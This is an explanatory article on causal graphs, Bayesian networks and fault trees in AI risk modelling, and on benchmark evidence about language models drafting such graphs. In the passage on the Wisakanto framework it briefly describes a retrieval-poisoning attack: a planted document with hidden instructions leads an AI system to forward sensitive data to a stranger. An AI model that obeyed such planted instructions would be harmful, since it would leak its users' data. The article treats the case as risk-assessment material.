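# Can language models be trusted to build the causal models used in AI risk analysis?

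## Causal models and how AI risk analysis uses them

A causal model represents what causes what. Engineers build causal models to find out how a reactor could fail, and epidemiologists build them to judge whether a drug or something else made patients better. AI researchers have begun to build them to trace how an AI system could harm people. The standard form is the causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which variables are connected by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop.

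AI risk analysis needs causal models because a capability leads to harm only under certain conditions. A language model, the sort of AI system behind chatbots, may write excellent malicious code in a test, but whether anyone loses money depends on who has access to the system, what those people want, how well their targets defend themselves and what happens after a break-in. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves.

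### A small causal graph

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether AI assistance makes phishing more successful. (Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access.) The analyst picks five yes-or-no variables: whether the attacker is skilled, whether the attacker uses an AI assistant, whether the message is convincing, whether the attack succeeds, and whether a public incident database records it. Six arrows seem reasonable:

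- Skill → AI use, because skilled attackers pick up new tools sooner.
- Skill → success, because skilled attackers know what to do with a stolen password.
- AI use → convincing message.
- Convincing message → success.
- Success → database record, because victims report their losses.
- AI use → database record, because an attack that involves AI attracts attention even when it fails.

Skill is a confounder in this graph, meaning a common cause of two other variables. Skilled attackers use AI more and also succeed more, so AI use and success would be correlated even if AI contributed nothing. Analysts can correct for this by adjusting for skill, which means comparing attackers of similar skill.

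The convincing message is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. If the analyst also adjusts for it by comparing only equally convincing messages, the AI will appear useless, because in this graph it helps only through the message.

The database record is a collider, a variable that two others cause. Adjusting for a collider can create a false association between its causes. Suppose 500 attacks use AI and 500 don't, AI has no effect on success, and 10% of each group succeed. The database records every attack that used AI but only the successful attacks that didn't. It therefore holds 500 attacks with AI, of which 50 succeeded, and 50 attacks without AI, all of which succeeded. Someone who studied only the database would conclude that AI cuts an attacker's success rate from 100% to 10%.

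So the analyst should adjust for skill but not for the other two variables, at least when estimating the overall effect of AI use. The analyst has to use the arrows in the causal model to tell confounders from colliders, because a spreadsheet of attacks doesn't label them.

Everything up to this point concerns the structure of the model, meaning which variables and arrows it has. The parameters are the numbers that go with them, such as the chance that an unskilled attacker with a convincing message succeeds. A Bayesian network has both. It is a DAG in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, and the probability of any full combination of values is the product of those distributions. For the phishing graph, with a vertical bar for "given":

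P(skill, AI, message, success, record) = P(skill) × P(AI | skill) × P(message | AI) × P(success | skill, message) × P(record | AI, success)

With yes-or-no variables, this takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 numbers, compared with 31 for five such variables without any assumptions about structure. Fewer numbers are needed because the analyst left out some arrows, and each omission is a claim about the world. For example, by leaving out a direct arrow from AI use to success, the analyst claims that AI helps attackers only by improving their messages. If AI also helps them write malware, changing the 13 numbers won't fix the model.

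*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats choosing the variables, their possible states and their connections as one step, and assigning values as another. The separation matters for language models because a system could be good at proposing connections and poor at estimating probabilities, or the reverse.

### Trees, chains, networks and diagrams

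Risk analysts mostly use a few specialised forms of causal graph, some of which are decades older than modern AI.

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Logic gates connect the branches. An AND gate requires all its inputs to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. Suppose an intruder can get into a network by tricking an employee (probability 0.3) or through an unpatched server (0.2), and the two are independent. The OR gate gives a probability of getting in of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the intruder must also run malicious code once inside, with probability 0.5, the AND gate multiplies the two probabilities to give 0.22. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE gate for routes that exclude each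 other. For example, a thief can smuggle data out over a covert network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but using one risks exposing the other.

An event tree works forward from a trigger, such as a loss of coolant. It splits each time a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail, until every branch ends in an outcome. According to Jackson and colleagues in the workshop report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply both kinds of tree on a large scale. They also warn that the classical method assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance. That assumption holds reasonably well for pumps and valves but much less well for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment.

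In cybersecurity, the causal model is usually an attack chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. Many analysts take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used these broad tactics after considering and rejecting a detailed attack tree for one typical company network. One network cannot represent a whole class of targets, data at that level of detail are sparse, and experts would have had to supply an unmanageable number of estimates.

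Bayesian networks are more general than trees and chains, and can contain them. Their main advantage is that one variable can influence many others. If an attacker's skill affects five steps of an attack, the analyst can draw skill once, with five arrows, rather than treat the steps as unrelated. The analyst can also reason from effects back to causes. Once they learn that an attack succeeded, the network raises the probability of whatever would have made success likely. But a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies. The network also cannot directly show defenders and attackers adapting to each other, because a DAG has no loops.

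An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions someone controls and outcomes that carry a value. In the phishing example, the analyst could add a node for money lost and a decision about whether to restrict access to the AI assistant, then compute which choice has the lower expected loss. The workshop report lists influence diagrams among the candidate forms for modeling AI risk, but finds no consensus on which form suits which risk.

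### From hazard to harm in one model

The ransomware model in Murray and colleagues' cyber report shows how structure and parameters combine. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In the model, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched internet-facing software, steal and encrypt their data, and aim for a ransom of around $100,000. The baseline version assumes that AI gives the attackers no significant help.

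The overall structure is a product of four factors:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The most likely value for the number of actors is 10, counting each group as one actor. The modellers estimated this using a series of rough fractions. They assumed that the main ransomware services have about 700 affiliates, that 200 of these are groups of the right size and skill, and that 40% of those groups target companies of this size. Of the remaining 80, they assumed that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that about 29% of those get in through software vulnerabilities, which leaves roughly ten.

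The modellers estimated 200 attempts per actor per year. They drew on three figures: 150 from the working hours of a ten-person team, 350 from historical counts of successful attacks, and 400 from the number of ransoms a group might need to stay motivated. They leaned towards the lowest. The two higher figures both assume a success rate of about 10%, so they are not independent of the next factor.

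An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each given that the one before it succeeded. The modellers used 11 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics as steps. They left out defence evasion, for instance, because the other steps' probabilities already reflect the chance of being caught, and counting it twice would exaggerate the difficulty. The baseline probabilities include 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for deploying the encryption. Those three steps have a combined probability of 36%, and the full attack succeeds technically about 10% of the time. About 30% of technically successful attacks lead to a payment.

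If 10 actors make 200 attempts each, that is 2,000 attempts a year, of which 200 succeed technically and 60 lead to payment. At $100,000 per payment, the ransoms total $6 million a year, not counting other damage to the victims. This calculation is simplified, because the modellers use ranges instead of single values. They put the number of actors between 1 and 40 and the attempts per actor between 75 and 500 (the 5th and 95th percentiles). Using both low values gives about $225,000 a year, and using both high values gives $60 million. To account for these ranges, the modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution of total harm.

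The last step is to add uplift, the increase in a risk, or in one of its factors, due to the use of AI. The modellers link the factors to an AI system's score on a test of hacking skill, so that a more capable system can raise the number of actors, their attempts, their chance of success at each step and the damage. In graph terms, the score is a proxy for a common cause of many variables.

### Three proposals for AI risk

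The ransomware model is one application of the general method in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, from the research group SaferAI. The method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the baseline without AI, pick indicators of AI capability (usually benchmark scores), estimate uplift from those indicators, and combine the estimates. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyber risk, the team started with 560 combinations and cut them to nine using criteria such as historical prevalence and realism.

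The numbers come largely from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining specialists' judgements. The team uses a variant of the Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss each other's reasons and then estimate again. The output is an estimate that a decision maker can check against a limit, such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. The model behind that estimate is deliberately simple. The published method sets to zero the "leak" term, which would represent routes to success that nobody listed, so a route the modellers missed adds nothing to the total. The choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have been common in the past.

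Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley address a different decision, when AI companies should add safeguards. Companies have published thresholds at which they promise to do so, often in words such as "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues propose breaking each threshold into measurable variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network. For phishing, the variables include how accessible a model is, how sophisticated its messages are and how well countermeasures work. The final node gives probabilities for states such as "low", "high" or "intolerable". An analyst can set that node to "intolerable" to see which causes become more probable, vary the inputs to find the most influential one, or enter the conditions of a hypothetical future.

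The group prefers networks to fault trees, which it considers too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs established historical datasets. The contrast with Monte Carlo simulation is weaker than it looks, since the SaferAI team uses a Bayesian network to run Monte Carlo simulations on experts' ranges. The two proposals differ mostly in scope. SaferAI's follows particular attacks through to a dollar amount, while the group's maps the many interacting conditions, including defences, that determine whether a threshold has been crossed.

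*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the risks that nobody thought to model. Probabilistic risk assessment uses fault and event trees and comes from nuclear power and aerospace. The paper's version gives assessors a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (the inputs and surroundings that let it act), and of the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine one aspect at a time at its maximum plausible level, keep the rest fixed, and look for harms that become possible.

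Assessors then map a pathway from source to impact for each harm, which they can trace in either direction. In one worked example, an AI system can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, a later query retrieves it, and the system forwards sensitive data to a stranger. Assessors rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning roughly an order of magnitude, rather than as point estimates. The framework explicitly prioritizes breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that such a systematic search can leave analysts with an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

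The proposals differ in how much work they require on the model's structure and on its numbers. In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, most of the work is finding the structure, and the numbers stay coarse. The SaferAI method fixes a fairly simple structure early, and the remaining work is estimating its parameters. The Berkeley proposal requires both, including probabilities for how each variable responds to combinations of others. A language model that drafts pathways well would therefore help far more with the Wisakanto framework than with the SaferAI method.

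### What different users take from a causal model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses the pathways to harm in a causal model, and their estimated likelihood and severity, to support its claims. Murray and colleagues give the example "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". Such claims depend heavily on the causal model being complete. An omitted pathway is a defeater, meaning a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or an inference in the safety case.

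A threat model describes who could cause harm, by what steps and against whom. It depends mainly on causal structure, and can be useful before anyone has estimated any numbers. If one capability turns out to enable a whole set of pathways to harm, testers know what to measure and defenders know where to concentrate their efforts.

Policy analysts need to know what an intervention would change, and that depends heavily on the direction of the arrows. In the phishing example, attackers who don't use AI succeed less often partly because they are less skilled. Taking AI away from skilled attackers would not make them unskilled, so the raw difference in success rates overstates what a ban would achieve. Parameters matter too, but rough values are sometimes enough. Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop report that two risk models can disagree about annual damage and still rank the available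 interventions in the same order. Enforcing a threshold is more demanding, because it depends on the absolute level of risk and calls for cautious upper estimates. A model may therefore be adequate for choosing between safeguards but not for approving a release.

### Why people want language models to draft them

Demand for these models is growing, partly because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for systemic risk modelling, but few people understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur well enough to build them. For the uplift estimates in their cyber report, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. Each estimate included a best guess, a range and a written reason, and the procedure has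 at least two rounds. According to the methodology paper, a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time commitment from each expert.

The human study covered one of the team's nine models. For estimates at scale, the team had a language model play five security specialists. Its figures for the ransomware model were close to the human experts' on probabilities but often much lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. The team used the language model to estimate parameters, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models for structure, with a language model suggesting hazards and people selecting from the suggestions. A language model can also produce an entire causal graph in minutes, with a plausible reason for every arrow. Those reasons might reflect knowledge of how the world works, or only surface association, which is the tendency of words or claims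 to occur together in text whether or not one thing causes the other.

Whether language models "can be trusted" with causal models is too vague a question to answer without specifying the task, the alternative and the decision involved. Listing variables, drawing arrows and estimating probabilities are different skills. A draft may be worse than what a panel of specialists would produce in a month, but better than what a small team would produce in an afternoon, or than having no model at all. The decision matters because a missing arrow in a draft that experts will revise takes them some time to fix, while the same omission in a safety case could lead to a dangerous system being used.

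## Why data cannot settle the graph, and what one wrong arrow costs

A team that distrusts the arrows in a drafted graph can use data to narrow the choice, but several graphs usually remain that fit the data equally well and differ in what causes what. Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables. Observation alone cannot distinguish such graphs, however large the dataset.

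### Graphs that fit the same data

Three of the variables in the phishing example are AI use, a convincing message and success. In the chain AI use → message → success, AI use and success are correlated, but not among equally convincing messages. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if the message is a common cause of the other two, so the three graphs are Markov equivalent.

A collider produces a different pattern in the data. In the database example, AI use and success were uncorrelated across all attacks but correlated among the recorded ones. Neither a chain nor a common cause produces this pattern (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*), so an analyst who finds it can orient both arrows into the collider.

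Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how to recognise equivalent graphs without data. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Joffe, Gambhir and colleagues (2012), in *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology*, warn that equivalent graphs can have "totally different causal interpretations". In their view, the structure of a causal diagram comes from knowledge of how the world works as well as from statistics.

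### One dataset, two effects

An invented example shows how much can depend on one arrow. Half of all attackers are skilled. Of the skilled attackers, 80% use AI, compared with 20% of the unskilled. In 1,000 attacks, one per attacker, the results are:

| Attackers | Attacks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Skilled, without AI | 100 | 50 | 50% |
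| Unskilled, with AI | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Unskilled, without AI | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Skill and AI use both affect success. The open question is the direction of the arrow between them.

If skill causes AI use, as in the phishing graph, then skill is a confounder and the analyst should adjust for it. In a population that is half skilled, the success rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 with AI and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 without it, so the effect of AI use is 0.10.

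If AI use causes skill, because attackers learn from the assistant, then skill is a mediator and the analyst should compare the raw rates. Attackers with AI succeed in 260 of 500 attacks (0.52), and attackers without it in 90 of 500 (0.18). The effect of AI use is now 0.34.

Both graphs reproduce every number in the table, because they are two ways of factoring the same probabilities:

P(skill) × P(AI | skill) × P(success | skill, AI) = P(AI) × P(skill | AI) × P(success | skill, AI)

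Data on a million more attacks would make the estimates of 0.10 and 0.34 more precise but would not help the analyst choose between them. The choice matters for policy. At present, 350 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. If a ban took AI away from every attacker, 300 would succeed according to the first graph and 180 according to the second, so the ban would prevent either 50 or 170 successful attacks.

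### What can break the tie

Background knowledge is the cheapest remedy. Three variables that are all connected can be ordered in six ways, and all six graphs are equivalent. Knowing that success comes after both skill and AI use eliminates four of them. An analyst who measured skill before anyone had an AI assistant could eliminate one more, since later AI use can't have caused earlier skill. (In reality AI use and skill may each increase the other, which a DAG can show only by treating earlier and later skill as separate variables.)

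An experiment would also work. If researchers assigned AI assistants at random, skill could not influence who had one, so the difference in success rates would be the assistant's effect. But criminals would not enrol in such a trial. Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* that experiments are often impractical or unethical in other fields too.

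A third remedy is to make stronger assumptions. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) points out that equivalent graphs can be told apart if the variables follow normal distributions with equal noise variances. That assumption doesn't help here because the variables are yes-or-no.

Sometimes one more variable is enough to tell which way an arrow points. Suppose some countries block the AI assistant, and the block affects skill only through AI use. If AI use builds skill, attackers in those countries will be less skilled on average than attackers elsewhere. If skill leads to AI use, they will be equally skilled. In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) analyses this four-variable case for linear models with normally distributed noise. When the extra variable has only a weak influence, the data can't reliably separate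 the two graphs, and an interval that is valid under both must stretch from one answer to the other, however much data there is. Reporting a separate range for each answer covers much less ground. In the attack example, there would be two short ranges, one around 0.10 and one around 0.34. A weak link between skill and AI use matters little, because the two answers then nearly coincide.

Where none of this is available, someone must choose each arrow's direction, and researchers now ask language models to do it. Long and colleagues started from the equivalence classes of four well-known networks and asked versions of GPT-3.5, now long superseded, to orient the undecided arrows. Their procedure tries to eliminate as many graphs as possible while keeping the chance of discarding the true one below a chosen limit. The models' answers generally brought the result closer to the true graph. But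 one version was overconfident, so the procedure underestimated the chance of discarding the true graph and accepted wrong arrows even under a strict limit.

One answer can also decide several arrows. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an algorithm takes the known directions and works out which others follow. Suppose the data show a line A – B – C with no collider at B, meaning that A and C do not both cause B. If an expert says that A causes B, then B must cause C. But if the truth is A → B → C and a language model answers that C causes B, the same reasoning leads the algorithm to conclude wrongly that B causes A.

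*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore uses algorithms to decide from data which variables are connected, then has a human or language model expert help orient only those connections. The paper takes this approach because earlier research found language models fairly good at choosing a direction between two variables but worse at telling causation from correlation, a weakness that people share.

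### Counting wrong arrows and counting wrong effects

The usual way to score a draft against a reference graph is structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. In the attack example, the two graphs are at a distance of one, and their effect estimates differ by 0.24. Other drafts at the same distance leave the estimate unchanged.

In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proposed counting wrong effects instead. Their measure counts the ordered pairs of variables for which an analyst who relied on the draft would miscalculate the effect of changing the first variable on the second. It assumes that the analyst adjusts for the changed variable's direct causes, as shown in the draft. In one of their examples, two drafts with five variables each differ from the true graph by one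 arrow. The draft with an extra arrow gets all 20 effects right, while the draft with a reversed arrow gets eight wrong.

In the attack example, suppose that skill causes AI use, so the true effect is 0.10, and that there is a fourth variable, the target's defences, which affects only success. The analyst could use a draft graph in two ways. They could adjust for the variables it shows as direct causes of AI use. Or they could fill it in as a Bayesian network, with probabilities taken from the data, and calculate the probability of success with AI use set to yes and then to no.

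| Mistake in the draft | Hamming distance | Intervention distance (out of 12) | Effect by adjustment | Effect from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Extra arrow: defences → AI use | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missing arrow: skill → AI use | 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Missing arrow: skill → success | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Missing arrow: AI use → success | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
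| Reversed arrow: AI use → skill | 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Skill left out entirely | undefined | undefined | 0.34 | 0.34 |

**Extra arrows** do the least harm in this table, and this is true in general. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) prove in *Adjustment Identification Distance* that a draft containing every true arrow gets a perfect score of zero on any measure in their family, which includes Peters and Bühlmann's. If ten variables are unrelated and a draft connects every pair, the Hamming distance is 45, the maximum, but the intervention distance is zero. With enough data, the analyst will find that the extra arrows have no strength.

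AI risk models often lack such data, and an expert asked how strongly one variable affects another may well give an answer above zero. So intervention distance penalises a language model too little for drawing too many arrows, at least when the numbers come from expert judgement.

**Missing arrows** cause different errors depending on how the analyst uses the graph. Without the arrow from skill to AI use, an analyst who estimates the effect by adjustment sees no reason to include skill and gets 0.34, but the filled-in network still separates skilled from unskilled attackers and gives the right answer. Without the arrow from skill to success, adjustment gives the right answer and the network gives 0.34. Without the arrow from AI use to success, the network shows no effect of AI at all. Adjustment would still find the effect, but few people estimate an effect that their graph rules out, so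 a safety analysis can miss a real pathway to harm.

**Reversed arrows** are worse. They turn confounders into mediators and mediators into confounders, so the analyst adjusts for the wrong variables and gets the wrong answer in both directions. Peters and Bühlmann prove that one wrong arrow among p variables can make at most 2(p − 1) effects wrong. For their five variables the maximum is eight, which is how many their reversed arrow makes wrong. If a whole chain is reversed, every effect is wrong, even though the reversed chain is Markov equivalent to the true one and fits the data perfectly.

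The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Peters and Bühlmann ran simulations with 40 variables and 100 observations. Of the methods they compared, the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs from data, had the best average Hamming distance but the worst intervention distance. They attribute this to the algorithm finding connections more reliably than directions, which supports leaving directions to someone with background knowledge.

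Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, go further and argue that experts should supply only an ordering of the variables from causes to effects. In their example, smoking damages the lungs, which leads to respiratory disease. A perfect expert asked only whether smoking causes respiratory disease would say yes, which wrongly adds a direct arrow to the graph but leaves the order correct. For graphs with six variables, they found that the Hamming distance from the true graph could range from 0 to 14 while the order stayed correct. If there are no hidden common causes, a correct order is enough to estimate any total effect, since the analyst can adjust for everything that comes before the cause. But a threat model also has to show the steps in between, which the order alone doesn't provide.

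Intervention distance also has weaknesses. It gives every pair of variables equal weight. When the arrow from skill to success is missing, the only error it counts is in the effect of success on skill, which no policy analyst would ask about. Henckel and colleagues let the user score only the effects of interest. Intervention distance also ignores the size of an error, so an error of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.24. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) addresses this by using data to measure how far apart the two graphs' predictions are.

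### When a variable is missing

Neither distance in the table is defined for the last row, because both compare graphs with the same variables. Peters and Bühlmann left hidden variables for future work, and *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) is an attempt to include them. Yet a missing variable can do more damage than any single wrong arrow, and it can distort a risk estimate even when the estimate doesn't involve an intervention.

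Suppose an attack has three steps, and records show that each succeeds half the time. An analyst who treats the steps as independent multiplies 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and concludes that 12.5% of attacks succeed. But suppose attackers differ in a capability that the graph omits. Half have high capability and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and half have low capability and succeed with probability 0.1. Each step still succeeds half the time overall. The chance that all three succeed is now:

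0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365

The first analyst underestimated the risk by a factor of almost three, even though every individual number was correct. If the steps were alternative routes and the attacker needed only one of them, assuming independence would instead overestimate the risk, giving 87.5% when the true figure is 63.5%.

AI risk modellers guard against this by asking for conditional probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked experts how likely an attacker was to succeed with malware, given that the earlier phishing step had worked. In the invented example, the correct probabilities are 0.5 for the first step, 0.82 for the second given the first, and 0.89 for the third given both, which multiply to 0.365. The method works only if experts realise that an attacker who succeeded at the earlier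 steps is probably capable.

The ransomware model also uses conditional probabilities, and Murray and colleagues note that linking the steps to an AI system's benchmark score captures some of the dependence between them. They acknowledge that their network gives the overall chance of success but can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success at another.

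Putting capability into the graph doesn't end the difficulty, because its arrows can still be wrong. Three drafts, each at a Hamming distance of one from the truth, show how differently this can turn out:

- With an extra arrow from the first step to the second, the estimate stays at 0.365.
- If the arrow from capability to the third step is missing, the estimate falls to 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205.
- If the arrow between capability and the first step is reversed, so that getting through the first step makes attackers capable, the estimate is again 0.365, because this graph is Markov equivalent to the true one.

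The reversed arrow causes errors when conditions change. Suppose criminals start selling stolen access, so that every attacker gets through the first step. Half of the buyers would still have low capability, and 41% of attacks would succeed, but the draft with the reversed arrow predicts 73%. A wrong arrow can therefore be harmless in an estimate of today's risk but badly misleading in a forecast or a policy analysis.

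Data on each step separately, perhaps from different reports, would not show that a variable is missing. Data on whole attacks would show that the first two steps succeed together 41% of the time rather than 25%, but not why. Averin and colleagues show that an algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes will draw a direct connection between the two variables. Other algorithms can mark the connection as ambiguous, but someone still has to identify capability as the missing variable.

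The same omission makes layers of protection look safer than they are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases. A condition that defeats every technique raises the joint risk to at least 1% even if it arises in 1% of cases, and that is a hundred million times the independent estimate. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven ways the techniques could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

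## How language models draw causal graphs, and what benchmark scores show

To draft a causal graph, a language model starts with a list of variables, usually with a short definition of each, and produces a list of arrows between them. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ mainly in how many variables the model considers at once. That number strongly affects whether the draft has too many arrows or too few.

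### One pair at a time

The simplest method is to ask the language model, for each pair of variables, whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the phishing example takes 10 questions and a network of 37 variables takes 666. A program then assembles the answers into a graph.

Nothing in this procedure prevents loops. A model could answer that skill leads attackers to use AI, that AI use leads to success, and that success makes attackers more skilled. Each answer is plausible, but together they form a cycle, so the graph isn't a DAG.

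More often, models draw too many arrows. As in the smoking example, a model given only "AI use" and "success" may well propose a direct arrow between them, because it hasn't been told that the message is also in the graph.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, measured such errors using 12 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), six published graphs and five styles of prompt. They asked about each direction separately, which took about 2.5 million questions. The models wrongly accepted 40% of the arrows that skipped a mediator and 36% of those that pointed backwards. They also accepted 28% of the other arrows that the reference graphs lack, so confusion over mediators explains only part of the excess. When the models wrongly accepted an arrow that skipped a mediator or pointed backwards, they stated at least 80% confidence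 more than four times out of five.

Precision is the share of a draft graph's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct arrows that the draft includes. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

Precision falls most in large graphs, because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them. Munin1, a medical network, has 186 variables and 273 arrows out of 34,410 possible ones. A model that found every true arrow and wrongly accepted just 5% of the others would add about 1,700 false arrows, so its precision would be 14%. The five larger models that Kumar and colleagues tested had an average precision below 2% on this network. Its variable names are codes, which made the task harder.

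### The whole graph at once

A second method is to put all the variables in one prompt and ask for all the arrows. The model can then place the message between AI use and success. Some versions add a second prompt asking the model to review its draft and remove mistakes.

LLM-BFS (breadth-first search) works outward from the root causes. The first prompt asks which variables have no causes among the others. In the phishing example, the answer should be skill. The next prompt asks what skill directly affects, which should give AI use and success, and later prompts ask the same about each variable reached. This takes at most n + 1 prompts for n variables. Every prompt includes the graph so far, and a program rejects any arrow that would close a loop. As a result, a wrong arrow accepted early can block a right one later.

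*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) compared these methods on 35 published graphs. The table shows results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on graphs with up to 10 variables. A reversed arrow counts as one extra arrow and one missing arrow.

| Method | Prompts needed for 37 variables | Extra arrows per true arrow | Missing arrows per true arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 666 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
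| Every group of three | 7,770 | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| LLM-BFS | up to 38 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| One prompt | 1 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| One prompt, then a review | 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The methods that used the least computation made the fewest errors overall. Babakov and colleagues suggest that a model exaggerates the links between variables when it considers only two or three at a time. But the pairwise drafts missed far fewer true arrows. An analyst mainly worried about overlooking a route to harm could therefore draft the graph with one prompt, then use the pairwise answers to check for missing arrows.

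Larger graphs are harder for every method. Across all 35 graphs, the one-prompt drafts had 0.33 extra and 0.68 missing arrows per true arrow, or about one error in total. A graph with no arrows would score about the same, because it would miss every true arrow and add none. The drafts are more useful than an empty graph because they contain about a third of the true arrows, but roughly half the arrows in them are wrong.

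All these methods need clear variable names. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) had to drop a network about growing barley because the models interpreted five different abbreviations as soil nitrogen content. Models also sometimes add their own variables. When the researchers gave Llama 2 the role of an epidemiologist, it connected most of its arrows to "urinary tract infection", which was not on the list of variables.

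The benchmarks also supply the right variables, whereas someone drafting a threat model has to choose them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would identify attackers' capability as a variable in the three-step attack.

### Voting

One remedy for unreliable drafts is to collect several and keep the arrows that most of them contain. Suppose five models each judge 80% of possible arrows correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the models are right, which has probability:

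0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942

Voting raises the accuracy from 80% to 94%, but if the models share all their errors, the accuracy stays at 80%.

Real models probably fall in between, since they learn from much of the same text. Suppose each of the five models gets 80% of the arrows right. All five get the same 10% wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent. The majority is then right on 89% of arrows, and adding more models of this kind could not raise that above 90%.

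Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery*, gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether pairs of variables in a property-investment network were causally related and was right 44% of the time. A majority vote of five independent models with that accuracy would be right 39% of the time.

A majority vote can also create a loop that none of the drafts contains. Suppose one draft has A → B → C, another has B → C → A, and a third has C → A → B. The arrows A → B, B → C and C → A each appear in two of the three drafts, so the majority graph includes all three and forms the loop A → B → C → A.

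The 2024 method of Babakov and colleagues imitates a Delphi study, except that the experts never see one another's answers. One copy of a language model acts as facilitator and writes profiles of several experts with different backgrounds. Other copies play these experts. Each first discusses how the variables might be related, then lists arrows between them. A program keeps the arrows that more than half of the experts propose, and an extra prompt resolves cases where two arrows join the same variables in opposite directions.

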